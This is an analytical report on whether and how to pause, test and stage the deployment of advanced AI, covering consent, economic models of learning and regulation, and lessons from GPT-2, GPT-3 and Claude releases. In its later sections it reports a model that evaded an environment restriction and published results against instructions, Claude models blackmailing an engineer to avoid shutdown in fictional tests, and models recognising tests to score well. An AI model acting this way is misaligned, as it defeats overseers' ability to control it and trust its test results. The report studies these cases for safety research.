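The heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies decide how much risk to take with AI, and everyone else shares the danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), compares the choice to one in a taxi. The driver, carrying a family, reaches a drawbridge that has begun to rise and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The driver gives the passengers that choice, whereas AI companies do not ask the people they put at risk. A new AI system could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts far more lives at stake, and nobody knows the probability of disaster.

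Häggström does not demand zero risk. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name a figure but says his is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well above 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

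Häggström bases his argument on the danger to people already alive, and has come to think that bringing in future generations is impractical and unnecessary. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of relying on that calculation alone because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses.

The Manhattan Project set a precedent for taking such a risk without asking the people whose lives depended on it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead. They were right, but as Häggström notes, a 1946 report on the question still called further work highly desirable.

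Medical consent is hard to extend to a whole population. Giving every person a veto would make almost any large project impossible. Without a veto, some people would bear a risk they had refused, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, Häggström criticizes him for saying nothing about consent and says that building superintelligence should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

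Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that studying a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. An analysis of costs and benefits can inform whoever ought to decide. This is a reasonable defense of the paper, but it does not authorize a company to act on the results. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Even if an opinion poll confirmed this guess, the result would not amount to a considered public decision.

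Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. A patient dying of cancer might want superintelligence as soon as possible and blame a ban if a cure came too late. Some people would call the ban a harm, while others would say the disease killed the patient and the ban only withheld a possible benefit. On either view, requiring unanimous agreement would rule out a forced delay as well as a launch.

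Voters can end a delay they come to see as a mistake, though too late for those who died in the meantime, but nobody can correct a launch that causes extinction. This gives a government a reason to require broader agreement for a launch than for a temporary delay. An indefinite ban is harder to justify this way, because each further year brings more deaths that a safe system might have prevented. Even a worldwide majority could not speak for young children, who cannot vote and would have the most years to lose in a failed launch.

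## Is it better to learn by building AI or by waiting?

The best length for a delay depends on what people learn during it. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for gaining information that comes only from building or using more of a technology. Learning by waiting means gaining information as time passes while the technology stays at its present level. Waiting postpones the technology's benefits, but building more of it can cause the disaster people hoped to learn about.

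### When the experiment itself can be fatal

In ordinary decisions, free information cannot leave a rational person worse off, because they can always ignore it, but this no longer holds when collecting the information could kill everyone.

In a hypothetical example, a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, full use kills everyone; otherwise it is harmless. People can begin full use at once, wait while they study the technology on paper, or run a small trial. If the technology is dangerous, the trial has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and if they survive, an 80% chance of revealing the danger. Waiting kills nobody but has only a 50% chance of revealing the danger. After waiting or running the trial, people go ahead with full use unless they have learned that the technology is dangerous.

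| Choice | Total risk if people always heed a warning | Total risk if they heed it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 10% | 10% |
| Wait, then decide | 5% | 7.5% |
| Small trial, then decide | 2.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the 2.2% risk comes from dangers that the trial misses. The probability that the trial itself is fatal is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The probability that a danger goes unnoticed and full use is then fatal is 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 2%. Running the trial would still be better than waiting even if it were much more dangerous, as long as a dangerous technology had less than a 37.5% chance of killing everyone during the trial.

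Evidence from a trial helps only to the extent that people act on it. If they ignore half of the warnings, the risk of the trial path rises by 3.9 percentage points, which is more than its entire advantage over waiting. The trial also lowers risk only for people who would otherwise have gone ahead with the technology. A society that would have left the technology alone raises its risk from zero by running the trial.

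People can also wait first and then run the trial. If the two methods catch dangers independently, the total risk falls to 1.1%. If waiting reveals only dangers that the trial would also have revealed, the total is 2.1%, hardly better than the trial alone. Study before a trial is therefore most useful when it can find problems the trial would miss.

### Two economic models with opposite advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a case for waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy, but nobody knows at the start whether it will have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors use the technology. The best plan is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt it first and the others follow as confidence in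 its safety grows.

Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, that it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

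Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from its misuse would exceed what it produces. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses little of it. If the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

These long delays depend on people learning at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might teach more. The technology in their model also keeps improving while most sectors avoid it, so the delays slow only its use. Delaying use would give little protection against a system that could escape from the laboratory that trained it.

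Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so society learns nothing without adoption.

Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, AI is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people can learn by using it and then stop, it is worth adopting up to a chance of about 39%, because what they learn can justify an expected loss in the first period. (The draft's printed formula would give 61%, but it has a minus sign where Gans's own payoff calculation has a plus.) If people cannot stop, they should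 adopt AI fully at the start only if the chance of harm is below about 15%.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| Way of learning | If people can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, can be faster for pessimists |
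| By waiting | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. In his model, the regulator learns from the harm itself and can still act afterward. People can learn about existential risk only from signs that fall short of catastrophe, so his argument for faster adoption applies to it only if dangerous AI systems usually give survivable warnings first. The hypothetical trial met this condition because it was far more likely to reveal a danger than to kill anyone.

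Gans also argues that laboratory study works well when conditions inside the laboratory match those outside, as with medicines and building materials, but badly when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first. By this reasoning, developers can learn something in a closed laboratory about whether a system tries to escape, but much less about how criminals or governments would use it.

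A warning is also more useful when people have something safer to switch to. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of early reactor designs and the industry stayed with those designs. He recommends funding several different approaches to AI, so that a regulator who discovers a serious flaw in the leading one has an alternative.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

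In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It learns from scaling up and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm to others or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can choose any combination of taxes, payments and limits.

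They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The cap rises sooner after good news and stays where it is after bad news. The firm can go more slowly without penalty.

The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm can learn and however much it likes risk. The first of the proof's two parts sets an upper bound on what any rule can guarantee. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than having the regulator make every decision itself.

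The second part shows that the speed limit always does at least this well. A firm that goes up to the limit does exactly what the regulator would have done. If it goes slower, it may have learned something bad, or may want to keep the option of stopping while it waits for news. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any danger that makes the firm hold back would make society want to hold back too. A tax is less reliable because one that restrains a cautious firm may not restrain a reckless one.

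The second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to change partway through. Any other such rule must at some point give the firm an incentive to continue toward the cap rather than stop short. The regulator would then do better to remove the incentive and let the firm stop. The firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the regulator's original promise.

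"Worst case" here refers to the firm's knowledge and motives, not to how dangerous the technology is. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the cap will be too high and the theorem gives no protection. The model also has a single firm, a regulator that can measure and enforce the cap, and a shared initial estimate of the danger. AI companies and their critics don't share an estimate, and much of their argument is about what it should be. The theorems support a particular kind of rule, but Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be or who should decide.

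One argument for building is that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even with a 5% chance of catastrophe over the three years since the letter, there would have been no catastrophe 19 times out of 20. The knowledge gained is a better argument, but the right comparison is with what people would have learned during the pause.

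Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best rule if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as researchers find fixes and governments write laws. They assume that making the technology safe gets harder, or at least no easier, as it grows, which favors waiting while it is still at a low level.

### Pausing once the system exists

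Bostrom assumes nearly the reverse, that researchers will make their fastest progress on safety just after the most dangerous system becomes available. His multiphase model divides the time before launch into two parts. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they could deploy, and safety progress during it is moderate because researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and launching it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use its abilities to help with their work. He divides Phase 2 into four subphases:

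- Phase 2a, lasting weeks to months, has very rapid progress as researchers probe the system and build ways to oversee it.
- Phase 2b, lasting about a year, has fast progress, although the most obvious problems are already solved.
- Phase 2c, lasting several years, returns to about the pace of Phase 1.
- Phase 2d has no fixed end, and progress depends on slow fundamental research or entirely new designs.

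Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years for a wide range of starting risks. A hypothetical schedule shows why, with a 20% risk if the system launches on the day it is ready.

| Subphase | Length | Fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 39% | 12.1% |
| 2b | 1 year | 50% | 6.0% |
| 2c | 5 years | 39% | 3.7% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% a year | still falling |

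Bostrom's timing formula implies that a person who cares only about their own lifespan should launch at the end of Phase 2b, after 15 months, and accept a 6% risk. Binder's rule, which counts the survival of humanity, gives a pause of just over six years if background risk is 0.1% a year. The two answers differ by five years, but both include waiting the first 15 months, which cuts the risk from 20% to 6%. Waiting the next five years cuts it by only about two more percentage points. Carlsmith, who gives future generations much more weight than Bostrom does in this paper, also expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable.

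Bostrom also finds that it is often best to speed up Phase 1 to reach the period of rapid progress sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends much more on counting only people now alive than the advice to pause does. If safety work in the invented schedule also cut the risk by 10% a year during Phase 1, shortening Phase 1 by a year would raise the final launch risk by about 0.4 percentage points and save only 0.1 points of background risk. Someone concerned with humanity's survival would therefore pause late but not hurry through Phase 1.

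The windfall is an assumption of the model. It is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a forecast of one. But researchers already have working AI systems, and each new generation may bring a small windfall. That would be a reason to pause briefly after every major step instead of saving the whole pause for the end. Carlsmith similarly prefers a system of checks in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new stage. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

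The best time to pause also depends on who will do the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he wants capable AI systems to do much of the work, which means they have to exist first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, would rather stop now and use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects biological methods for this to take more than a decade, and he doubts that governments could sustain a pause that long.

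### Testing before launch

In the multiphase model, decision-makers know how risky the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption in another version, where the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time the risk falls by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

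By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The tests are good at separating terrible systems from tolerable ones but poor at finer distinctions. For example, if the risk stayed fixed, it would take about six passes in a row to double the odds that it was 10% rather than 20%.

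When developers can test a system before launch, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes through an earlier launch and sometimes through a safer one. The percentage gains are small, which he attributes partly to the tests being rare and insensitive.

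Tests also become rarer as a pause goes on, because each one has to wait for more safety progress. On the invented schedule, researchers would run five tests in the first 15 months and only two in the next five years. This is another reason why the early part of a late pause is the most useful.

The model may overstate the value of testing in two ways. In the model, a failed test is harmless, but a realistic test of a very capable system might give it a chance to do damage. The odds of passing in the model also depend only on the system's true risk, but a system that recognized the test and behaved well until launch would pass far more often than it should. Bostrom points out that the value of testing also depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans based on the results.

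### What can go wrong during a late pause

In Bostrom's model, the danger from AI comes at launch. But a system capable enough to escape its developers is already dangerous while they study it, and using it to help with safety research means running it every day. In Gan's terms, training the system carries step hazard, and a late pause then adds state hazard.

Even a small risk from keeping the system in the laboratory is enough to shorten the best pause. In the invented schedule, Phase 2c lowers launch risk by about 0.6 percentage points in its first year. If the laboratory risk is more than about 0.5% a year, humanity would do better to launch after 15 months than to wait six years. Waiting the first 15 months would still be worthwhile at a risk of several percent a year, because safety improves so quickly during that time. If training the system was already likely to be fatal, only a pause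 before training could have helped.

A late pause is also hard for outsiders to check. A company can announce that it is holding back a system while using it internally to design a stronger one, so capability keeps advancing. The public may not know the system exists. A late pause therefore needs to limit internal use and the training of successors as well as public release.

Theft is a greater danger in a late pause than in an early one, because there is a finished system to steal. A thief would get the dangerous capabilities but might not continue the safety work. Carlsmith also worries about leaks through inspections. If an international body has to approve each new stage, its inspectors may need to see a country's most valuable technical secrets, and any that leak could speed up illegal projects elsewhere.

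Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years. Bostrom estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A company acting alone may therefore have time for Phase 2a but not for the rest of the pause his model favors.

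Commercial pressure is strongest when the product is ready to sell. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage it may cause, and a company with a finished AGI would be constantly tempted to do the same. The first example in this section gives an idea of how much risk this could add, since the trial path became almost three times as risky when people ignored half of the warnings.

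Bostrom also warns that a short pause could become permanent, because the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing the launch.

An early pause avoids many of these problems because nobody yet has the most dangerous system. But researchers also learn less about that system, and Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped more.

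### Unused computing power and sudden jumps

Another objection to both early and late pauses is that AI capabilities might jump when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Computer chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. This unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. A jump would give safety researchers less time with each new system, and AI Impacts adds that society would have less time to adjust.

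Catching up quickly after a pause is not always more dangerous. In Gan's model, a developer whose computing power has grown during a pause passes through the later levels faster. This reduces the state hazard at each level and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. The built-up computing power, or overhang, can add danger if ζ, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure of how sharply step hazard rises with speed, is above one.

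In the earlier example, a stretch of progress carried a 1% state hazard and a 4% step hazard. If developers cover it in half the usual time after a pause, the total falls from 5% to 4.5% when ζ is one, but rises to 8.5% when ζ is two. In the second case, safety work during the pause would have to cut the danger by about 41% to bring the total back to 5%. If it cut the danger by 10% a year, that would take a little over five years.

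AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. The nearest cases were land speed records, which showed a partial catch-up that did not last, and perhaps the US navy between the world wars, where international politics probably mattered more than technology. One reader objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. This objection is strong, so the historical search is weak evidence that AI would behave the same way.

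The size of a jump is also uncertain. In a reply to the post *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, one reader estimated that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. The figure assumes three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last. Recent generations have come about two years apart, so three years would more likely bring one or two, which would make the factor 4 to 16. A ban on large training runs might also reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement.

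*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that an overhang would make a pause harmful overall, and that a pause would only help less than it first appears. The second is much easier to defend. If developers caught up completely after a pause, the final system would arrive no later, but researchers would still have had extra time to study the earlier ones.

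In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument for racing ahead. They argue that alignment research has to proceed one step after another, and that building more AI systems as early as possible does not solve that problem. They also point out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then pushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes any later overhang larger. This is a good reason to doubt that the argument guided his decisions, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

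An overhang can also make a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both sides obey while computing power continues to grow. At the start, the side that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six. Inspectors would then have half as long to notice a violation and respond.

Much of the danger comes from how a pause ends. AI Impacts gives the example of a ban that ends all at once, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Gan cites, warns of a very fast advance when an international agreement ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that unused computing power does not matter while a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it. Governments could replace the ban with an adaptive speed limit, so that developers start using the unused computing power gradually and regulators can stop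 the increase if tests go badly.

That solution works only while governments can enforce a limit. In the most extreme case Bostrom considers, a pause lasts until consumer computers can run dangerous models, and by then no government could control how quickly people used them.

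## Does experience with released systems make later ones safer?

Experience with one AI system lowers later risk only if what people learn from it still holds for the next. OpenAI has released its models on that assumption since GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI feared malicious uses of GPT-2, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It released a medium version in May 2019, a large one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, the intervals gave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding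 by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to publish the largest one.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that detection software had more trouble recognizing text from larger models, but became more accurate when trained on such text. These results were useful but modest. OpenAI had no reason to stop at any stage, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have. OpenAI also couldn't have undone a stage that went badly, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it.

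Other researchers limited how much time OpenAI could gain by releasing GPT-2 in stages. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that several of them reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019. One announced that he intended to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment attributes the company's early caution over GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to practice for the jump was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and gives this as its reason for iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 report supports his complaint, because releasing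 a model in stages and studying each one was already iterative deployment, and caution was part of the method.

If developers conclude from GPT-2 that the people who worried about it looked silly, they will want strong proof of danger before they hold anything back in response to the next warning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues, however, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do, and that releasing it gradually was a sensible way to find out. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop.

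Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies similar reasoning to the rules for managing AI risk. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core. AI could cause harm in far more ways, and nobody can yet study the future systems that cause the most concern. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take decades to develop, so he would rather companies adopt rough policies now, including conditional promises to pause, and revise them often. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discusses.

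Karnofsky's proposal is easier to defend than releasing an untested system, because a company can rewrite a bad policy, and trying one out adds little danger unless people mistake it for real protection. But he admits that it may be impossible to get solid answers about some risks until systems that clearly pose them exist, and by then the danger may be significant. A rough policy can therefore help a company prepare for a dangerous system, but the company may still not know whether building that system is safe.

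### Faults that testing had missed

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, while keeping the model on its own computers. Nearly two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that existing tests had weaknesses it hadn't known about. In response, it developed new tests and classifiers, programs that help it detect harmful text. The company says real use taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

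Experience with released systems plausibly makes later ones safer from misuse. Gans's point about social media applies here, since a laboratory cannot easily reproduce what a large and varied public will try. GPT-3 was also a safer experiment than GPT-2 in one respect, because OpenAI could change the safeguards or cut off a user after release. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a developer can responsibly be much bolder with a model it still controls than with one anybody can download.

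OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fault in the system's own behavior. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction on their computing environment. The new one often kept trying, and in one case it got around the restriction and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests, which suited shorter tasks, had not caught this behavior.

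OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious evasion of the safeguards.

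This is good evidence that closely watched use can reveal faults in time to repair them, but it is weaker evidence about the next model. OpenAI checked the repairs on the same model, in situations like those that had prompted them, and the period without serious trouble lasted only a few weeks. The incident also had an effect that nobody could reverse, because other people had seen the posted results and built on them before OpenAI withdrew the post. Those results were harmless, but stolen code or instructions for a weapon would be just as hard to take back.

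The company also learned all this without a public release. In the invented example from the start of the report, limited internal use would fall between study in use and study in a closed laboratory. It would provide some of the knowledge gained from study in use, with less exposure. Sometimes even internal use is unnecessary. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessments during the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models helped reveal a tendency to take extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas.

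A developer who wants to justify a public release by what they will learn from it should therefore say which lessons require public use. Misuse by strangers is a good candidate, but a model's tendency to evade restrictions is a much weaker one, since employees can discover it under closer supervision.

Public release can also speed up the whole industry. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's 2022 release of ChatGPT mainly caused a surge of interest in language models and spending on them, and brought OpenAI far more money. Those effects shorten the time available to study each later system, so they count against the release even if the chatbot itself did no serious harm.

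### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic staged access to its model Claude Mythos by type of user. Mowshowitz describes in *AI #163* how the model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave cybersecurity companies access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

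The value of this head start depends on how fast people can fix the flaws the model finds. In an invented example, defenders report 5,000 flaws to software maintainers, who fix 200 in the first seven months. At that pace, fixing the rest would take another 14 years.

Maintainers could get faster, perhaps by using AI to help write and test fixes. The 4% figure also counts all flaws equally, so it understates the defenders' progress if the 200 fixed flaws include the most dangerous ones in the most widely used software, and overstates it if maintainers started with the easy fixes.

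When an AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, giving defenders a model that is even better at finding flaws mostly adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. A list of those flaws would also be valuable to a thief. Defenders would benefit more from their head start if maintainers had more money and staff, or if the head start were longer. But Anthropic does not control its length, because it ends when someone else builds or steals a similar model. Outside researchers, for example, reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had published all of it.

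Fixing software flaws would reduce existential risk a little, since an AI system trying to escape its developers would probably depend on them. But the protection may not last through the next stage, because a stronger model will probably find flaws that the current one missed, perhaps while many of the earlier ones remain unrepaired. Staged access works best if developers expand it according to the share of serious flaws that maintainers have repaired, since most could remain unrepaired after a fixed number of months.

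### Failures that allow no second try

In all these cases, people survived the fault and could respond. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people will probably solve a problem when they can see it and try again, so if AI does destroy humanity, the cause is likely to be a problem they could not solve this way. Capabilities might jump too quickly, the system might hide the problem, or training might teach it to look good to its overseers without being safe.

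Suppose, for example, that there is a 90% chance that every serious fault in AI will first appear in a form people can survive, and a 10% chance that one will stay hidden until it is fatal. Developers then spend ten years finding and fixing visible faults. They would have the same record of success in either case, so the record shows that they can fix the faults they find, but the chance of a hidden fatal fault is still 10%.

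"First critical try" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the first time people run a system that could kill everyone if something is wrong with it. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but he objects that those lessons then have to work in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

Those conditions may change the system's behavior. A system with bad goals but little power might do best by cooperating, because its developers would correct or replace it if it misbehaved. The same goals could lead it to act very differently once it could take control. Its earlier good behavior would then be poor evidence of how it would act with more power, even if the developers had seen a lot of it.

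A system can behave differently in tests without sophisticated planning. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a simulation of evolution in which a researcher tried to remove mutations that made digital organisms reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that reproduced faster. This worked at first, but then reproduction began to speed up again because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment and stop reproducing there.

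Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, partly because it recognized when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to distrust the score. Anthropic had trained the model on invented dilemmas much like the ones in its blackmail test. The model almost never chose blackmail in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models did. Developers who looked only at the test would have thought they had solved a problem that they had mostly hidden.

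Korzekwa also argues that the danger can begin before release. A car with bad brakes threatens the public only once it is on the road, but a sufficiently capable AI could escape or manipulate its developers during development. OpenAI's long-running model supports his point on a small scale, since it acted outside its permitted environment while still in internal use. Learning from a limited release would come too late if the system was already dangerous in the laboratory.

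One reply is that people can prepare for the last step even though it may have to work the first time. Weak systems often conceal things badly, so researchers can study how concealment arises in them, build methods to detect it, and check those methods against cases where they know the answer. This would give developers some information about the hidden 10% in the example above, which ordinary repairs do not provide. The evidence would be most convincing if the same methods kept working as models improved.

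Another reply is that people can influence whether they get a second try. They can move forward in smaller steps, test systems that exceed human ability in only one limited area, and keep those systems where a failure is survivable. Willison (2023) quotes a similar suggestion from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Developers usually release major new models at long intervals, but they could also release versions saved at successive points during a single training run, each slightly better than the last.

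How much experience with released systems helps depends partly on how the risk of a surprise changes with the size of each advance. Suppose one large advance has a 16% chance of a fatal surprise. If a step a quarter of that size has a quarter of the risk, four such steps still have a total risk of about 15%. If the risk falls with the square of the step's size, each small step has a 1% risk and the total is just under 4%. Small steps reduce risk substantially only in the second case, and only if developers study each version before making the next.

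Mowshowitz doubts that progress will stay smooth enough for experience with released systems to make later ones safer. He thinks several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, may already have been sudden changes in what AI could do. He also expects safeguards to fail at about the same time as failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both. A small increase in training could then have a large effect on risk. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. In a 2025 statement, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and says that a future system may have to stay in a secure setting or go only to trusted users.

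The objection also applies to AI research that doesn't involve releasing anything. Nobody can test a theory of superintelligence on a superintelligence, so theorists have to guess how well their theories will carry over, as do researchers who study weak models in a laboratory. Only a decision not to build such a system avoids the problem. For anyone who intends to build one, the useful comparison is between lessons that are all uncertain to some degree.

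In the invented two-stage example, studying the system in use cut the later risk from 30% to 15% at a present risk of 3%, and laboratory study cut it to 22% at a present risk of 0.5%. But the lessons might be worthless for the stronger system, which would leave the later risk at 30%. The table shows how likely study in use must be to succeed for it to be better than each alternative.

| Alternative | Chance that lessons from use must carry over |
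|---|---|
| Rushing | More than about 10% |
| Laboratory study whose lessons always carry over | More than about 67% |
| Laboratory study whose lessons are equally doubtful | More than about 27% |

Lessons from current systems may not apply to later ones. This favors laboratory research over release only if the lessons from release are less likely to apply, for example because they concern the habits of today's customers. Laboratory lessons may be less reliable than those from release if they come from artificial tests that a model can recognize.

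### Experiments on whether lessons carry over

In the Claude 4 blackmail problem, a change in how people used AI made an established safety method inadequate, without any jump to superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training was mostly responsible, because the great majority of it consisted of ordinary conversations. That training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it did not transfer well enough to models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

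The researchers then tested which kinds of training would carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in three sets of fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3%, and a training set roughly three times larger lowered it to about 1%.

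Training on a quite different kind of example gave the same improvement in the fictional dilemmas with about 1/28 as much material. In these examples, a human user faced the ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice but never had to act itself. This training also did better than the other methods on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

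In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

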